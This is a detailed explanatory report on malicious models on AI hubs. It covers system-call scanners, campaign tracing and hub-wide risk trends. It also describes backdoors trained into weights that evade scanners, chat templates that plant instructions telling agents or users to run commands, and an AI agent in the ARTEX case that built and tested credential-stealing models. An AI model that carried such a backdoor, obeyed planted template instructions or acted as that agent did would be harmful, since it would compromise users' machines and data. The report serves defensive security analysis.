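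ModelShield first worked out how to load the model. The weights file ended in `.bin`, which several formats use, so the name alone did not identify the format. In such cases, ModelShield checks the first bytes of the file and the configuration. It then chooses one of five ready-made Python environments, each with different library versions. It also generates a suitable input for later, such as a token sequence for a language model or a random image for an image model.

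ModelShield replaced the library's loading function with a wrapper that attached a label to the running task and then loaded the model as usual. The label contained an identifier and the current phase, in this case loading. Monitoring code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, looked up the label each time the task made a system call and gave a linked label to any new process the task started.

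The record began normally, with Python opening the weights file, unpacking it into a temporary folder and starting to read the contents. The last 110 bytes contained a pickle instruction to run a shell command. Python then started a new process, which led to a shell, and a fourth process tried to connect to an outside server. An ordinary system log might have shown only a shell using the network, but the labels connected that activity to the loading of this model.

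If a model loads without trouble, ModelShield switches the label to execution and gives the model the prepared input. This second phase matters because a pickle file can return an object that does nothing until someone uses it. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in their main test, 19 acted only at this stage.

ModelShield then compares the recorded system calls with 195 behaviour patterns, treating the two phases separately. Each pattern is a series of steps. One pattern for stealing credentials goes like this:

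1. The program opens a file that normally holds a private key.
2. It reads from that file.
3. It connects to an outside address.
4. It sends data over that connection.

For each pattern, ModelShield tracks which step to look for next and moves on when it finds a matching system call. The steps must also be connected, so the program must read from the file it opened and send data through the connection it made. The amount sent must be plausible given the amount read, allowing for encodings that make data longer. Without these conditions, a model that read a system file and separately downloaded its weights could be mistaken for one that steals data.

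The fake Qwen2 model matched a pattern for running malicious code when it launched the shell, and another for remote control when it tried to reach the server.

The patterns fall into eight groups. The largest, with 83 patterns, covers information theft, and others cover ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to gain extra privileges. Ali and Case drew the patterns from known malicious models and documented attack techniques. To look for gaps, they had GPT-5.5 read the system calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless. It flagged one model with a hidden command that created a file, and this became the 195th pattern. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, so a person checked its suggestions.

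ModelShield can only record what happens during the test. A payload may run only on a certain date or with a certain input, or need a library that the test environment lacks. A Windows payload will fail because ModelShield runs on Linux. Some attacks would leave no trace even under ideal conditions. Mir2k's, for example, relied on the user copying a command. Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic scanners together.

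### What RE-MOAT allows a model to do

ModelShield needs a pattern for each kind of harmful behaviour, whereas RE-MOAT works from a description of normal behaviour and flags everything else. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that RE-MOAT's approach suits models better than ordinary software. PyTorch models all use the same library to load and run, and most of their system calls come from that library, so their normal behaviour is similar. Text editors may behave quite differently from one another for good reasons, which makes it hard to say what a text editor should never do.

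The researchers wrote a separate list of permitted actions for each combination of framework and phase. When a PyTorch model is loading, for example, it may:

- read files from the Python installation and the model's own folder
- write to the temporary locations that PyTorch uses for loading
- print text on the screen
- change settings within its own process
- ask for the time

A model may not use the network, start another program or read the user's documents. Under these rules, the fake Qwen2 model would have triggered an alert as soon as it started a new process, whatever that process did next. Keras needs a slightly longer list of permitted actions because it runs a small system program to find out what kind of computer it is on.

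To write the lists, Digregorio and colleagues generated 600 harmless models, took about 1,000 more from Hugging Face, and recorded what they all did. An analyst then checked each new action to make sure an attacker couldn't abuse permission to perform it. For example, the analyst might have to narrow permission to read a whole folder to a few named files. The five finished lists have 4 to 21 entries each. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

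RE-MOAT also has to distinguish the model's system calls from those the framework makes at startup, so it imports the libraries and checks the hardware before it begins recording. It sends itself a signal just before it loads the model and another just after, and examines only the system calls in between.

The two systems disagree about some fairly simple cases. The results below follow from the published rules and tests, for a PyTorch model that is loading:

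| What the model does | ModelShield | RE-MOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its own weights | No alert | No alert |
| Prints a message | No alert | No alert |
| Creates a harmless text file in the user's folder | No alert | Alert |
| Reads a private key but does nothing with it | No alert | Alert |
| Reads a private key and sends it to a server | Alert | Alert |
| Starts a shell | Alert | Alert |

ModelShield and RE-MOAT respond differently when a model reads a private key. ModelShield raises an alert only if a harmful step follows, because legitimate software sometimes accesses sensitive files by accident. RE-MOAT raises an alert immediately, because a model has no reason to open the file. RE-MOAT's approach seems more useful for detecting early signs of an attack, because something in the test environment might have stopped the payload before it could send the key.

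RE-MOAT's approach should also work better against new techniques. Digregorio and colleagues tested this with 31 attacks, most of which exploited flaws in Keras, using old versions of the software or turning off its protections. RE-MOAT flagged every attack, although it had no rules about the flaws. While studying harmless models, the researchers also used RE-MOAT's records to find a weakness in Keras that was not yet public, which let one model load another from outside the file and bypass Keras's safe mode.

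RE-MOAT needs maintenance because if a new version of PyTorch starts reading an extra system file, the tool may flag every model until someone updates its list. This did not happen with the versions that Digregorio and colleagues tried, but they accept that it could. Missing libraries are a more immediate problem. In their large test on Hugging Face, they had to leave out 10,815 of the 88,789 files because they needed software that wasn't installed. That test also covered only the loading phase, so it would have missed a payload that activated only when the model ran. RE-MOAT has no defence against malware that detects monitoring and hides its malicious behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no models that do this, but it is common in other malware.

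### Behaviour learned in the weights

A model can pass all these checks even if its maker trained it to misbehave. In one kind of attack, called a backdoor, the maker trains the model to give normal answers except when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a coding model might usually write sound programs but add a security flaw when a request mentions a particular company.

A model with a learned backdoor is an ordinary set of numbers. The file is the right size and contains no forbidden function, and the publisher can distribute it as safetensors. The backdoor needs only the normal program for running the model, whereas malware hidden in the spare bits of the weights, as in the EvilModel study, needs separate code to extract and run it. A scanner has some chance of finding that code.

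Recording system calls doesn't help much either. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the matrix arithmetic a model uses to produce its answers makes no system calls, so RE-MOAT can't distinguish a good answer from a sabotaged one. ModelShield's made-up input is unlikely to contain the trigger, and even if it did, the resulting bad answer would match none of the 195 patterns. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a model's learned behaviour. So do Kellas and colleagues, who treat backdoors in the weights as a separate problem that needs its own layer of defence.

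A backdoor in a chat template is easier to deal with than one in the weights, because an analyst can read the template and a user can replace it. Comparing a model's weights with the original's can rule out an added backdoor only if the two files are identical. Differences are normal, because quantisation alters nearly all the weights and fine-tuning is meant to change them. There is no simple way to tell from the changed weights what the model has learned to do.

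Testers can give the model many different prompts and examine the answers, but they may never find the trigger. Missing it is most serious when the model controls an agent, because a bad answer can become a command on the user's computer. Monitoring the agent's system calls could catch the command, but only once the model is already in use.

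## Which patterns in accounts, names and edits reveal an attack campaign?

File scanners check one model at a time. They don't flag an empty repository or detect that a stranger has published the same file under three names. An analyst who compares repositories can see both, and can also show that several malicious models belong to one campaign, a series of attacks by the same person or group.

Honest volunteers also publish in bulk, reserve names, copy each other's files and correct their mistakes, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether any of these patterns comes from an attack.

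### Bursts of uploads

In late November 2026, attackers posted thousands of pages offering fake computer game cheats on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog counted 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories. A Space normally hosts a demonstration of an AI model, but it can also serve an ordinary web page. JFrog followed only one attack to its end, and it led to a program that steals passwords. In the latest wave, a new repository appeared about every 30 seconds for 11 hours, or roughly 1,300 in one night.

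The attackers on GitHub used 1,557 accounts for 1,559 repositories, so the obvious check for a burst, counting how many repositories each account had created in the past day, would have found almost nothing. But they had registered all those accounts in mid-November, so an analyst who grouped repositories by account age would have seen a spike.

On Hugging Face, the attackers used only 175 accounts, with about 20 Spaces each. A simple count of Spaces per account could have caught these, but a filter for new accounts would have failed because most were created in 2025. JFrog suspects that the attackers hijacked some of them. For older accounts, a sudden change in activity is a better signal than age. For example, someone who has published one speech model in a year might add twenty game pages overnight. The same accounts also held 201 model repositories, some with the same pages and some empty,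 so anyone who monitored only models would have seen about 5% of what the campaign put on the hub.

A volunteer who quantises a newly released model may use a script to publish it in a dozen sizes within an hour. Students on the same course may all register in one week and upload nearly identical exercises, which resembles the GitHub pattern. The repositories' contents usually distinguish these cases from a campaign. The volunteer's should hold full-sized weights and a tag naming the original model, and the students' weights will differ slightly because each student trained their own. The repositories JFrog described all promoted cheats, bots and similar tools. Their owners had also given one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or about 200 per repository. Stars are public, so an analyst can check whether the accounts that starred a project all registered in the same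 week and mostly star each other's projects.

### Empty repositories

One of Mir2k's twelve empty repositories was called Qwen4-27B, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, and people were expecting a fourth generation. The attacker probably meant to fill the repository around the release, when many people would be searching for that name and few genuine copies would exist.

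Honest publishers leave repositories empty as well. THOX, which develops its own models, states in the model card for ThoxForge-7B-GGUF that it left the repository empty on purpose, because the model still invents a career history when asked about a founder of the company. The card directs readers to another repository, where they can request access to a working version. Other publishers are less careful to explain. In the hub discussion *gguf?*, sid7 asked why a repository with GGUF in its name had no GGUF files. The publisher replied that the existing files were a placeholder for later work and promised to add a note. Before that exchange, visitors had no way to distinguish the repository from one whose name someone was holding for an attack.

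Unlike THOX, which reserved the name of its own model, Mir2k reserved the names of other people's future models. This isn't conclusive, since a volunteer might plan to quantise a model as soon as it comes out. But such volunteers have usually published working conversions before, and Mir2k was a new account. An empty repository can't hurt anyone, so there is little to report to the hub at this stage. The sensible response is to put the account on a watch list and inspect the first file it uploads.

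### Imitated names

A model's identifier consists of an account name and a model name, and an attacker can imitate either. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes an attack that imitated both. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then one of the most popular repositories on the hub. It copied the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and nearly all of its model card, and added a Python file that downloaded a password stealer onto Windows computers.

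Checks for imitation often look for names one or two letters away from a famous one. Ignoring capitals, "open-oss" is four single-character changes away from "openai", so such a check would have missed the account. The model name, which is the second half of the identifier, is easier to catch because the attacker copied it exactly. An analyst can list every repository that has the same model name as a well-known release but a different owner.

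That list will be long, and most of its entries will be harmless. bartowski, a volunteer who publishes quantised models, announced a plan to leave the developer's name out of the titles of models from major developers because the result looks cleaner, giving bartowski/MiMo-V2.5-GGUF as the example. The title after the slash could pass for an official one, but the account name before it identifies whose copy it is. Open-OSS, by contrast, chose an account name that was easy to confuse with the developer's. A copied model card is weak evidence of an attack, because honest volunteers often reuse the original description. Comparing the file list with the original release is more useful. A quantised copy should have different weights, but it doesn't need a script that downloads a program from elsewhere.

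### Identical files under different names

The timdedid account published the same GGUF file, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, in three repositories on 21 and 22 November. It listed the model as Qwen3.8 in one title and as Qwen3 in the other two. More titles presumably gave the file more chances to appear in a search.

Kj0rdan's *GGUF / GGML model mirror* also contains exact copies, in this case of four models by other people. According to the model card, the mirror keeps a fixed version at a stable address because original repositories sometimes disappear or change. The card lists the source of every file, so an analyst can compare each copy's hash with the one at the source. If they match, the copy is exactly as safe or unsafe as the original. The timdedid account, by contrast, gave the same file two different version numbers, which nobody who wanted to preserve a model would do.

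Cornelißen confirmed that the timdedid model on Ollama was malicious by checking its hash, without downloading the model. Ollama provides a manifest, a short list of a model's components and their hashes, and the model file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report. The model had yet another title, so a search for the Hugging Face titles would not have found it.

### Mir2k, day by day

Mir2k is the clearest example of an upload that the attacker made malicious later. The table shows what an analyst could have seen at each point, using dates from Faisal and from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

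| Date | What the account did | What an analyst could have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Created 14 repositories and uploaded the first model | The reserved names deserve watching, and the model file is longer than its tensor table allows |
| 24 November | Uploaded the second model | This file is too long as well |
| 26 November | Replaced both chat templates | The model now tells users to run a command that extracts a program from the file |
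| About nine hours later | Replaced both templates again | The attacker is improving the attack |

If all 14 repositories date from 22 November, the second model's repository was empty for two days. An analyst who dismissed the placeholders as clutter would have missed one the attacker was about to use.

Until 26 November the account could have passed for a hobbyist's. Both models were "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests, and the first title also included "abliterated", a term for a common way of doing this. All five models that Düzgün found advertised something similar. Cornelißen points out that this doesn't make a model malicious, but users have to trust whoever made the changes as well as the original developer. The extra bytes, however, were suspicious from the start, because a faulty conversion tool might have left half a megabyte of filler but not a complete Windows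 program.

Changing a template is also normal. For a GGUF model, the edit history shows only that the publisher replaced a file of several gigabytes, so an analyst has to compare the templates in the old and new versions. A legitimate fix usually changes formatting marks, and the original developer may have made the same fix. Mir2k's change instead added the French instruction about the command.

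The second change is even harder to explain innocently. It fixed the command, which would have worked only if the model file was in a specific place in the user's Downloads folder. Neither change had anything to do with how the model processed a conversation.

It is unclear why the attacker waited four days. The attacker may have wanted a clean template to survive early inspection while downloads built up, but the hurried correction suggests that the command may not have been ready. People who downloaded the models before 26 November have the hidden program but not the instruction that would start it. They still need to delete the file, and an analyst who examines only their copy of the template will find nothing wrong.

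### ARTEX and the account with two names

The ARTEX case took less than a day. ARTEX is a Chinese-made hacking tool that combines AI agents with software for scouting out targets. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in November 2026 that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed copies. ThreatRoundup summarises JFrog's investigation of one that had started publishing on Hugging Face on 24 November:

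1. A new account published a supposed Llama model containing code that steals credentials.
2. Fourteen seconds later, the code ran on the machine that had made it. It collected that machine's secrets and saved them to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them.
3. The account created nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loads. (A tokenizer splits text into the units that a model reads.)
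4. Five hours after the first model, the account returned under a different user name and published a supposed Mistral model. It had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning.

Two more repositories were meant for stolen data, bringing the total to 13. Hugging Face disabled them all the same day. The two for stolen data were empty, so the only known victim is the agent's own operator.

The operator's leaked data included an OpenAI API key, a database password and the agent's task list. It showed that the agent was using GPT-5.4 and had a phishing server, which imitates a trusted site to collect passwords. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the models during an ARTEX task, but it couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

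The account's code was written to collect real passwords, which a demonstration doesn't need to do. The second model also searched for folders and services that seemed to belong to one particular system for running models, so the operator probably had a target. The owner of that system could have authorised a test, but it would have been reckless to put a working credential stealer where any stranger could download it. Most of the account's other activity could be innocent, since developers upload broken files to debug a loader and people change their user names. Some of the Python files had "evil" in their names, which is more typical of a researcher's demonstration than of an attack.

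JFrog recorded the account's ID, which stays the same when the user name changes. Without the ID, the new user name might have hidden the connection between the two models. A collector that stores only user names would have recorded the account as two unrelated publishers, or perhaps recorded only one of them if it checked the hub once a day.

The ID may also show when the account was created. It has 24 characters and resembles the IDs generated by MongoDB, a widely used database. The first eight characters of a MongoDB ID give its creation time in seconds since the start of 1970, written in base 16. This account's ID begins with 6b04f9e8, which is 1,795,488,232 seconds, or 02:43 UTC on 24 November 2026. That date is consistent with JFrog's description of a fresh account.

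### Abandoned names

IDs also help with the opposite problem, when two accounts have used the same name at different times. Suppose a research group closes its account, and a stranger registers the name and creates a repository with the same title as one of the group's old models. Any program that still requests the model by name may now receive the stranger's files. A search for misspelled names won't catch this, because the name is correct.

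An analyst who has kept a record of account names and IDs can see when a name has a new ID. Without such a record, the ID's apparent creation date may be enough to show that the account has changed. If a 2023 paper cites a model and the account's ID dates from 2026, the current account can't be the one that hosted the model when the paper was published.

A new owner may be an attacker, the original group replacing an account it closed by mistake, or an unrelated person who wants the same short name. The titles of the new repositories help to distinguish these cases. An unrelated person would be unlikely to recreate the group's exact model titles. The group would, but it could also restore the original weights, with the same hashes as older copies, and confirm the new account on its website. If the titles match but the files differ and the group hasn't confirmed the account, there is good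 reason to warn people who still use the name.

### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026, the company Pluto Security reported a campaign that had been making money. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories on seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small Qwen2 models for testing and targeted people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. Those cards are also good for mining cryptocurrency (earning digital coins by performing calculations).

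The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed mining software, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if anyone stopped it. It also removed miners that other criminals had left on the machine. Some versions in the campaign opened a reverse shell as well.

The custom code in qwen2-tiny should have raised suspicion, because Hugging Face's standard library has supported Qwen2 since early 2024 and an ordinary Qwen2 model loads without any Python files from the publisher. A developer might include some for an experimental variant, but an analyst would expect that code to define parts of a neural network. The model's title and size were not suspicious, since small test models are common. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and neither caught the script.

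Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in an account used for testing. Test accounts are useful to analysts because people often try things out there before they think about concealment, though an honest developer's test account might be just as untidy. After Pluto Security complained, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the connected accounts, but within days the attacker had published 19 more repositories. If the total of 31 covers both waves, the first had 12. A later version added a script for breaking out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run their software.

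Ali and Case's six-week sample of ModelScope uploads contained nothing malicious, but this campaign reached that hub too.

This was almost certainly a live attack. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its researchers also watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

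The attacker's identity is much less certain. Pluto Security describes a Chinese-speaking criminal because the code has comments in simplified Chinese, the control servers are at Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity fit. But anyone can rent a server from Alibaba Cloud, and the comments may come from copied code. The evidence is decent support for the attacker speaking Chinese, but not for anything more specific. The same applies to the traces of French in Mir2k.

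### From one confirmed model to the rest

An analyst who has confirmed one malicious model can use its traces to look for others:

1. List everything else the account has published, including Spaces, datasets and empty repositories, and record the account's ID.
2. Search the collected hub data for the same file hashes, then for the same chat template or Python code.
3. Extract any server addresses, cryptocurrency wallets and access tokens from the payload, and search for those.
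4. Look for the same names and hashes on other hubs and software registries.
5. Examine each result by hand, and start again with any new traces.

HiddenLayer linked one repository to six more on a separate account, which had nearly identical code for downloading the malware and used some of the same servers, according to longform.social. It also connected parts of the operation to earlier attacks that used misspelled package names on NPM.

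A search by file hash misses code that is only nearly identical. A common way to find such code is to split each file into short overlapping sequences of words and symbols, then divide the number of distinct sequences two files share by the number that occur in either. If one loader has 100 distinct sequences, another has 110, and they share 90, the two contain 120 in total, so their similarity is 90/120, or 75%. Two programs that do the same routine job can also score highly, especially if both authors copied an example from a manual, so it is best to remove such standard code before comparing the rest.

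Investigators sometimes have to start with evidence from outside the hub. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious NPM package whose operator used Hugging Face to distribute malware and later to store stolen data in private datasets, which a crawl of public repositories cannot find. Satou extracted the same JavaScript payload from four different programs and traced their distribution to a group of connected public identities.

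The malware in the game cheat campaign finds its control server by reading an address from a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. The attackers have changed the contract 14 times, most recently to replace the server's domain. A list of blocked domains will soon be out of date, but every copy of the malware that reads this contract probably belongs to the same operation. Changes to a blockchain remain public, so an analyst can also recover the earlier addresses and search for them in older malware.

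A shared trace is stronger evidence that repositories are linked when few unrelated repositories contain it. Fogel and colleagues' figures work out at about 575 GGUF files for every distinct chat template, so two models sharing an ordinary template is very weak evidence of a link. A template that contains a hidden command and appears in only three repositories out of three million is much stronger evidence. Shared servers can also mislead. The timdedid template sent agents to a script on a hacked WordPress site, which a different attacker could also have broken into.

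Similar methods are even weaker evidence of a single attacker. Düzgün counts two attackers behind the Mir2k and timdedid accounts, although the accounts published within days of each other. Both offered uncensored GGUF models and hid instructions in chat templates, and the goal of both was to get someone to run a PowerShell command on Windows. But ThreatRoundup's list of indicators contains no file, server or account that the two campaigns share. The template technique was already public, so two criminals could easily have learned it separately.

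Copies and hijacked accounts can make a campaign look larger than it is. After Hugging Face blocked qwen2-tiny, a copy was still available from another account, which could have belonged to the attacker or to somebody who had duplicated the repository without reading the script. The hub had good reason to remove the dangerous copy either way, but an analyst shouldn't count its owner as an attacker without more evidence. The models a hijacked account published before the takeover belong to the victim, so the analyst has to find when the account's behaviour changed and count only what came after.

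## Which trends across the hub show a risk growing?

A campaign shows what one attacker did. To find out whether a kind of attack is becoming more common, an analyst has to compare the whole hub at different dates and decide beforehand what would count as growth, because on a hub this size almost every number is rising. It is reasonable to call a risk emerging if hub data shows at least one of these changes:

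| Change | What to record | Example | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting | Date of the earliest known upload with the feature | A chat template that orders agents to run a script, November 2026 | Nobody had looked before |
| Rising share of uploads | Repositories with the feature, divided by all repositories created in the same period | Models that need custom code | A bulk import, or a better scanner |
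| Spread to a new format or hub | First date in each format and on each hub | The timdedid model on Ollama | Automatic copying between hubs |
| Move from proof of concept to live attack | Dates of the first demonstration and the first harmful use | Hidden template instructions, 2025 to 2026 | A researcher's test with a working payload |

A first sighting is the weakest evidence of growth. A live attack is the strongest, because it means someone has tried to cause harm.

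Trends are hard to see when counts are small. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models in November 2026. If a second scan found eight, the rise could easily be chance, because a count of rare, independent events typically varies by about the square root of its average, which is a little over two for an average of five. Malicious models also aren't independent. One account published three of the five, so a single attacker with a script could double the total in an evening. Counting campaigns instead of models avoids that problem but leaves only two cases.

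### Shares and counts

Hugging Face grew from 2,669,509 model repositories on 28 February 2026 to 3,273,389 on 26 November, an increase of 23%. The raw count of any feature would therefore also have risen by 23% if its share of repositories had stayed the same.

GGUF models show how large this effect can be. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 of them in the hub's own listing in January 2026. According to Faisal, Düzgün's scan in November covered 226,310, or 44% more. But the hub also grew, from probably about 2.5 million repositories in mid-January, judging by the upload rate in Wu and colleagues' crawl. On that estimate, GGUF's share rose only from 6.3% to 6.9%, and the hub's growth accounts for about 70% of the apparent increase. The two counts also used different methods, so even the small rise in share may not be real.

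A risky feature's share of new uploads shows growth much earlier than its share of the whole hub, though it also fluctuates more. For example, suppose that 2% of three million repositories have the feature, and that its share of new uploads then doubles to 4%. After a month with 100,000 uploads, its share of the whole hub will have risen only to 2.06%.

The share of models that are malicious can also mislead. If someone uploads 50,000 empty repositories, the share falls although nobody is safer. And if the share stays the same while the hub grows, a team that has to investigate every malicious model will have more work.

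### Custom code on five hubs

The largest study of custom code is by Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. They started with a list of 15 hubs and kept the five that are open to the public, let outsiders collect data on every repository, work with standard loading tools and allow custom code. On these hubs, a repository counted if it met any of three conditions:

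- it had the tag `custom_code`
- it contained a file called `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`
- it contained a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`

They made an exception for OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, and included everything on it. The last four columns below give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something.

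| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

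The selection rules probably include some repositories that don't need custom code, because an `__init__.py` file is an ordinary part of a Python package. The Hugging Face total is also older than the study, which is dated January 2026. Wu and colleagues' crawl implies that the hub passed 2.1 million repositories around mid-October 2025.

Many Python files in a repository never run when a user loads the model. Siddiq and colleagues therefore mapped which functions call which others, starting from the files that the loading library opens first. This reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009 that could run during loading. They then applied Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which look for weak or careless code, and YARA, which looks for patterns known from malware.

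Bandit produced about 95,000 findings on Hugging Face, but 78% were uses of `assert`, a Python statement that stops a program if a condition is false. Python can skip these statements in some settings, so they are unreliable as security checks, but in model code they mostly check that blocks of numbers have the right shape. Another 11% were supposed hard-coded passwords. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit looks for text stored under names such as "password" or "token", and language-model code constantly uses "token" to mean a piece of text. The 3,803 places where code downloaded something from the hub without specifying a fixed version deserve more attention, because the publisher could later change what the user receives.

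Semgrep's results were closer to real security problems. Nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of saved data, mainly pickle, and 494 findings were uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. CodeQL was less helpful, because more than 98% of its findings were comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret. This flaw is serious in a login page but hardly matters in code that runs on the user's own machine. The double meaning of "token" may have caused false findings here too.

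On Hugging Face, 83% of YARA's matches were for a rule that identifies a file format for three-dimensional engineering models (JT) rather than an attack. Two other rules look for software that checks whether it is in a virtual machine, as malware often does to avoid analysis. Each matched 1,260 times, which suggests that the same text triggered both. Siddiq and colleagues call such matches malicious code in their conclusion, but in their results they more accurately call them indicators rather than confirmed malicious behaviour. They also ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which reported nothing in the code that could run during loading.

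The study measures exposure rather than attacks. Many users don't understand what they are agreeing to when they allow custom code. In 612 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found people who thought the setting only let the library load metadata. None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while a model loads.

It is harder to tell whether this exposure is growing. The number of new custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, but Siddiq and colleagues don't divide the monthly counts by total uploads. Based on the 2025 average of 3,139 new repositories a day, custom-code repositories made up about 5% of uploads in April. By August the count had fallen to 1,258, or 1.3% of uploads, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of sustained growth.

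They attribute the April peak to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which volunteers rushed to adapt. Llama 4 may have contributed, but Qwen3 came out on 29 April, so it had only two days to affect the monthly total. An analyst could test the explanation by using lineage tags to count the April repositories derived from either model.

### How copying produced OpenCSG's spike

OpenCSG gained 1,013 repositories with custom code in June 2024, 4 in July, 3,863 in August and 3 in September. An analyst who saw only July and August could wrongly conclude that custom code had become nearly a thousand times more popular.

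Siddiq and colleagues trace the August peak to version 0.7.0 of OpenCSG's software, which added mirroring, a feature that lets a program copy thousands of repositories from other sites. They think the quiet months were due to technical rebuilding, during which the site probably blocked new repositories. Of the custom-code repositories they found on OpenCSG, 79% appeared in two bursts, in June and August.

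The mirroring explanation is convincing, although it is based on the timing of software releases rather than a comparison of the copies with their originals. Siddiq and colleagues also link the August peak to OpenCSG's support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. That can't be right, because Anthropic didn't publish the protocol until November 2024.

Dividing by total uploads might not have removed the spike, because the imported repositories could have contained more custom code than OpenCSG's usual uploads. A better method is to match file hashes across hubs and count each set of files once, under its earliest date. This should move most of August's repositories back to the months when developers first published them elsewhere.

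Bulk copying still matters for security because mirrors can spread a malicious original to hubs with no documented malware scanning, such as OpenCSG. The copies may stay online even after the original is removed.

### Is safetensors replacing pickle?

If publishers moved from pickle to safetensors, the oldest route of attack would gradually close. Most evidence suggests that they are moving, but estimates of how far the change has gone vary widely.

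*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports more than 700,000 safetensors models on Hugging Face, which would be about 38% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues collected the same year. Siddiq and colleagues give the share as 6.6%, citing Laufer and colleagues. The two figures must measure different things. One may count every repository that contains a safetensors file and the other only those with a particular label, but neither study gives enough detail to confirm this. Wu and colleagues give an explicit rule, which is to count a model if its structured metadata has a safetensors entry. Measuring a trend requires applying one such rule at every date.

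Casey and colleagues followed individual repositories over time, which avoids that problem. They chose 1,032 that existed before safetensors came out in September 2022 and that still had changes in 2024, then examined 4,889 changes to their model files. They found that safetensors adoption was rising and that much of it came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. This is good evidence about publishers who maintain old models, but the sampled repositories made up only about 0.1% of the hub at the time. The number of conversion requests is weaker evidence of interest, since anyone can ask the tool to convert anyone else's public model.

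*DITTO* (2026) reports pickle files in 929 recently created, popular repositories, or 9.3% of those examined. Kellas and colleagues had found pickle models in about 45% of popular repositories in March 2025. Much of this apparent drop may come from the samples, since Kellas and colleagues included older popular models and *DITTO* covers only recent ones.

Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing in 2025, and that models available only as pickle received more than 400 million downloads a month. These pickle-only models included 29 of the hub's 100 most downloaded models. A shift to safetensors in new uploads can therefore take years to protect users, because they keep loading older files. Publishers also often keep the pickle version when they add a safetensors one, so the number of safetensors models can rise while the number of pickle files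 stays the same.

### Flaws in hosted applications

Hubs also run applications built around models, such as those on Hugging Face Spaces. These applications may put people at risk who only type something into a web page and never download a model.

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. They found that 139,475, or 14.3%, used a version of Gradio with at least one of five known flaws that could let an attacker run code. Gradio is a library for building web pages around models. Among applications that use Gradio, the share with a vulnerable version was at least 30%, because Gradio and a similar library, Streamlit, together account for about 462,000 applications on the two hubs that Gu and colleagues checked for these flaws. But having a vulnerable version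 doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit it in a particular application.

Another flaw comes from how Hugging Face builds an application's web address. It joins the account name and the application name with a hyphen, so two different pairs of names can produce the same address. A stranger may therefore be able to claim the address of a deleted application. Gu and colleagues found 438,967 applications with names that would allow this. The danger arises when another website still displays the deleted application. Of the 152 websites they found displaying Hugging Face applications, nine pointed to a deleted one at risk. Their search could have missed many websites, but the gap between 438,967 and nine is a good reason to check what a large count includes before using it to measure risk.

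Gu and colleagues also found signs of live attacks in 27 applications with apparent backdoors and 43 with cryptocurrency miners. One backdoor had been online for a year, and another user had copied it by duplicating the application. Duplication can spread honest mistakes even further. Hugging Face's official training application, which had 32,678 public copies, writes access tokens to logs that outsiders can read.

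Hosted applications are therefore a risk worth tracking, but one survey can't show that the risk is rising. The 3,501 Spaces in November's game cheat campaign don't show it either, because they came from a single operation and few would have matched Gu and colleagues' rules. Running the same rules on a new collection would give a usable second measurement.

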